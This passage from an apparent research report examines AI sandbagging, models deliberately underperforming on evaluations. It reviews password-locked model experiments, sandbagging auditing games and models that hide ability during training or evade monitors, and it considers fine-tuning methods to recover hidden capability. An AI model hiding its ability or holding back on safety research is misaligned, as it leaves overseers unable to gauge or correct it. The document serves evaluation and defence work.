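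In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while other sources of progress become harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely in an interview. The October statement is better evidence of whether progress had accelerated because it cites a measured trend. But a steady trend is weak evidence that AI contributes little, and the company cannot infer from it how much more its models could do after further training.

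These statements also show that a company's conclusions depend heavily on the measure it chooses. A safety team concerned about oversight would want to know how much of the research AI now does, even if the next model arrives no sooner than expected, while a team concerned about sudden acceleration would look mainly at the pace of progress.

### Where observation can replace a fine-tuned copy

The best argument for relying on internal use is that it involves the real actor, the company's own staff. They use whatever version the company has trained for them, so the results already include any benefit from further training. They also have the company's private code, best scaffolds and processors, and they work on problems that matter to them, including vague ones that last for weeks and that no benchmark contains. The safety team also avoids creating a dangerous research model that the company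 would not otherwise have made.

What staff achieve with a model is still only a lower bound on what the developer could achieve with it. Researchers may have had the model for only two weeks, or may distrust it and give it only simple work. The company may also have postponed a planned round of research training until processors are free. None of this would reduce what the model could do three months later.

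Observing internal use can therefore replace testing a fine-tuned copy for measuring how much current models already speed up research, provided that the observation covers unreleased models. It is not enough when the company needs to know whether a model could cross a threshold before stronger security is ready, because internal use would show the crossing only after the preparation should have been finished.

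A developer that already makes internal versions can get some of this warning with little extra work. Each time it trains one, it can run that version and the shipped model on the same unseen research tasks and record the difference. Anthropic's CoBench results allow this comparison for Model 2 and Mythos 5. After several models, the developer would have a record of how much its further training usually adds, and could include that amount in the margin below its threshold.

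That history would be a poor guide if the company were about to spend far more on research training than before, or had found a better method. A company whose researchers use the same version of the model as its customers would have no such history. In those cases, the developer would have to train a copy, at least on a small scale, to find out how much its next round of training could add.

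## Models that hide their research ability: the password-lock experiments

A test of a closed model may need fine-tuning even if it concerns only customers, who cannot retrain the model. The model may perform below its ability in the test and show that ability later, in ordinary use. Doing this deliberately is called sandbagging. It makes the score too low whichever actor the test concerns, and fine-tuning is one of the few ways to correct it.

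A model could have a reason to sandbag, because a high score may lead the developer to restrict or retrain it. Redwood Research compares this to a warden who asks a prisoner to try to escape to see how clever the prisoner is. *Propensities Please* (2026) creates a similar incentive in a test of data analysis. Models learn from invented documents that the developer treats high scorers as capable of falsifying research results and trains this ability away, which greatly weakens their other skills. An answer counts as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, reading the full transcript, judges the error deliberate. The test shows what a model might do if it believed in the incentive, but it doesn't show whether models have sandbagged on real evaluations.

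There is little evidence that models already sandbag on their own. METR (2025) collected 32 unprompted cases of models giving up on tasks with ample resources left, but the models may not have given up deliberately. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, models prompted to underperform on machine-learning experiments evaded simple AI monitors, though people would have noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this well without the example that its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training once they knew enough about how it worked, but mostly lacked the tendency to act on that reasoning.

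### Standing in for the model

Redwood Research calls the remedy generalization-bounding elicitation. Where human-bounding elicitation has a team stand in for an attacker, here a specially trained version of the model stands in for the model itself, as it might behave outside the test. With $S$ for the test score, as before, let $S^*(x)$ be the score the model would get, with the same weights, if something in its later use led it to do its best. The tester looks for a modification $m$ such that

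$$S(m(x))\;\ge\;S^*(x).$$

This condition doesn't depend on anyone's budget. A large budget is useless if the model still hides its ability after training, and one engineer with a good example may be enough to stop the hiding.

Testing a helpful-only model takes fewer resources, and it should address habits that also appear during helpful-only training, such as a general reluctance to do harmful tasks. But it could miss a model that sandbags on only a few important tests. To catch such a model, the developer needs task-specific fine-tuning.

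### The password-locked models of 2024

To find out whether fine-tuning can recover hidden ability, researchers need models that they know are hiding something. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them on two kinds of example:

$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(\text{problem},\ \text{weak answer})\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{problem with password},\ \text{strong answer})\}.$$

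A password-locked model answers as well as it can when the prompt contains the password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. For code and mathematics, the locked models had seven billion parameters and the weak model had one billion. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore full performance without the password, on problems they had not used to lock the models.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

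Poor demonstrations restored less performance, however many there were. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often remained far below their own performance with the password. On a task of explaining the mistake in a piece of code, even good reference answers did not restore full performance, probably because the model could not imitate them closely.

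Training on one subject usually restored performance on other locked subjects, even when each had its own password, though less reliably on the multiple-choice questions. Training on a subject that the lock did not cover was not very effective.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and then trained on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, this required 32,000 graded answers, whereas training on demonstrations needed only one demonstration in the best case. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When the model was locked to produce random text, there were no correct answers to reward.

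These recoveries may have been easy partly because of how the researchers built the locks. In a toy experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through later fine-tuning. A password is also a much simpler rule than a model's own judgement about when to hold back.

### Later tests

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested a harder version of the problem. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. Both sandbaggers had 70 billion parameters and imitated a model with eight billion. Without training the models, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. They were confident that only one model was safe to deploy, and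 it was a sandbagger.

Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers, although the investigators ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. The training was less useful for detecting sandbaggers, because some honest models also improved by around ten percentage points. Even with training allowed, the investigators got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging without first proving that it is there.

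Jang and colleagues tested a more direct form of resistance by training models to withhold ability during reinforcement learning on biology questions and on coding tasks relevant to AI research. Some of these models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning while performing normally elsewhere. Training on good examples then quickly restored their performance. For one set of coding tasks, the researchers selected only high-quality examples from a smaller model. Examples from a weaker model can therefore be good enough if someone can identify the best ones.

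*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a possible alternative to fine-tuning. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its internal activity to match its state when it answers honestly. It recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models, but failed on a harder lock that keeps disrupting the model's internal activity as it runs. It also needs a few cases in which the model is known to answer honestly, and a tester who suspects sandbagging may not have any. Supervised fine-tuning remains the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

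### Does the model also hide its ability in training?

A developer who relies on fine-tuning has to argue that a model that sandbags on the test would also sandbag on the training tasks, and that training would then remove the sandbagging.

The claim about the training tasks fails if the model underperforms on only some kinds of task. Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers in the auditing game, underperformed on many kinds of task, and training it on almost any of them improved the others. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks barely improved its hacking score.

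Random sampling doesn't solve this when the important tasks are rare. Suppose that a model sandbags on 1% of research tasks and the tester draws 100 training tasks at random. The chance that none of them is a task on which the model sandbags is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%.$$

If one or two do appear, they have little influence on the average result, so training may leave the behaviour in place.

Training on expert demonstrations could also fail because models can often tell their own text from someone else's. A model could learn to continue an expert's demonstration well and still underperform when it has to write the whole answer itself. Redwood Research suggests mixing human passages into the model's own output at irregular points, so that the model cannot tell whose text comes next.

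### Does training remove the hiding?

Training on demonstrations can only be relied on up to the level of the demonstrations. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* puts the guaranteed level at

$$\min(\text{quality of the demonstrations},\ \text{the model's ability to imitate them}).$$

If a model plays chess like a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games, it may have been better than a grandmaster all along. The same problem arises in AI research once models outperform the people who write the demonstrations. These people can compensate for a while by working for a week on an answer the model produces in minutes. But the best approach for a model may differ from the best one for a person. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts, so a model that copied the experts closely might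 do worse.

For open-ended research, there may be no good demonstrations, as Taylor and colleagues point out. The tester then has to use reinforcement learning, which requires a grader who can recognise good work and a model that sometimes produces it. The usual methods compare several attempts at the same task, so they provide no training signal if the model makes every attempt equally poor.

Hiding ability is easiest for a model that already knows which answer to avoid. For example, a model that knows of a secret software flaw can avoid mentioning it. Redwood Research is less worried about cases where the model doesn't yet know what works, because it may then stumble on a good approach. Much of AI research is like this. A model can seldom be sure which change will speed up a training script before it runs the experiment, so it would have trouble avoiding every good one. It could still pick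 one mediocre approach and stick to it.

Joe Carlsmith's *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes a more optimistic rule that, with rare exceptions, if a model is capable of a task and people can check the result, existing training methods can get it to do the task. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models. It fits the password-lock results fairly well, and many AI engineering tasks are easy to check. Jang and colleagues produced models that resisted reinforcement learning, but training on demonstrations still worked, so their result limits the hypothesis only for reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is much less reassuring about choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

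### An army of engineers

Developers have a strong incentive to find out why a research assistant is underperforming, which gives a protection against sandbagging that is missing for most dangerous abilities. Redwood Research argues that a model that sandbags on research in general would face "an army of ML engineers trying to make them better at research".

The experiments support this for broad sandbagging. One demonstration on a different task exposed much of what Cedar was hiding, and a developer trains its models on far more coding and experimental work than that. Engineers would also try another method if the first one failed. But if a model had always held back, its results would look like the normal limits of the technology, and nobody would know that it could do better.

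The argument is much weaker for a model that sandbags on a few strategic tasks. Anthropic's staff said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not manage vague, week-long projects or set priorities. There is no sign that the model was hiding these abilities. But a model that wanted to stay below a threshold for automated research would have good reason to hide them, because they determine whether it can replace a researcher and are among the hardest to demonstrate or grade. It could still be excellent at debugging, so its users would have little reason to complain.

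A model might also hold back only on safety research. Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 puts widespread sandbagging on safety-relevant research first among eight routes to harm, according to METR (2026). The test of how much the model speeds up AI development could then still be accurate, while oversight fell behind because the model contributed less to oversight than it could.

If the model sandbags only when it recognises a test, staff may notice during internal use that it solves problems it failed in the evaluation. This check is unavailable before internal use begins, and it misses a model that also sandbags during internal use.

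### Choosing the training tasks

To guard against selective sandbagging, the tester has to train the model on the same kinds of task as the test, using different problems. This conflicts with another precaution, which is to test on a different kind of research work from the training so that scores aren't inflated. If the score doesn't rise when the kinds of work differ, the model may be sandbagging only on the test tasks, as Oak did. A careful tester would therefore run both versions.

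The training set should include the tasks that matter most for the threshold, even if they are rare in ordinary research. The training tasks should have the same tools, length and format as the test tasks, so that the model cannot easily treat the two differently. For week-long projects, the developer could train on records of its own staff's successful projects and use reinforcement learning on the parts it can grade.

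The developer can also test its procedure by locking some of the research ability of one of its own models behind a password, giving the model to a team that doesn't know the password, and seeing how much of the ability the team recovers. Failure would show that the procedure is too weak, but success would be less conclusive, because a model that is really sandbagging might hide its ability in a different way, and developers can only lock abilities that they have already seen the model use.

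### Revealing ability and adding it

Fine-tuning against sandbagging is meant to reveal what the model can already do. Fine-tuning to represent a developer or a thief is also meant to add what that actor could teach it. The same training run can do both, so its gain has two parts:

$$S(m(x))-S(x)=\underbrace{H}_{\text{hidden ability}}+\underbrace{A}_{\text{added ability}}.$$

If the developer is the actor, the tester needs only the total, because the developer could get all of it. For customers of a closed product, only $H$ matters, because the hidden ability might appear without any change to the model's weights, but no customer could add $A$.

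The auditing game shows how easily recovering a hidden ability can be confused with teaching a new one. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points came from something besides removing the lock, perhaps a new skill or an ability that even the unlocked model was not using. In tic-tac-toe, training on one demonstration gave most of the models nearly perfect scores because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves.

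The training method doesn't show how much of a gain from fine-tuning is hidden ability being recovered and how much is new ability being taught. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely. The size of the gain doesn't show this either, because a model that hides an ability and a model that lacks it can start with the same score.

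The amount of training needed is more informative. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs from $n$ training examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i-L\big].$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error in bits on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L$ is the finished model's average error in bits on new examples. Suppose the error starts at 5 bits and ends at 1. If it drops to 1 after three examples, the total is $3\times4=12$ bits, which suggests the model already had the ability. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 2,000 bits, and the model was probably learning something new.

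*Bits That Count* reports that, in experiments, revealing an ability the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning.

These measures are still hard to apply to AI research. A ten-hour experiment has no single correct answer to measure error against, and a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the required format. A deeply hidden ability may also take more training to reveal, as it did in the models locked from the start, and would then look newly learned.

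A tester of a closed product can still fine-tune the model on a handful of demonstrations, then add more and record how the score changes. If the score jumps after the first few examples, the tester should count the higher score when judging whether the model has reached the threshold, even if customers are the only threat actor, unless the tester can trace the jump to formatting or copied answers. A slow rise over thousands of examples is more likely to reflect ability that the training added, which matters mainly if someone with the weights would pay for that much training.
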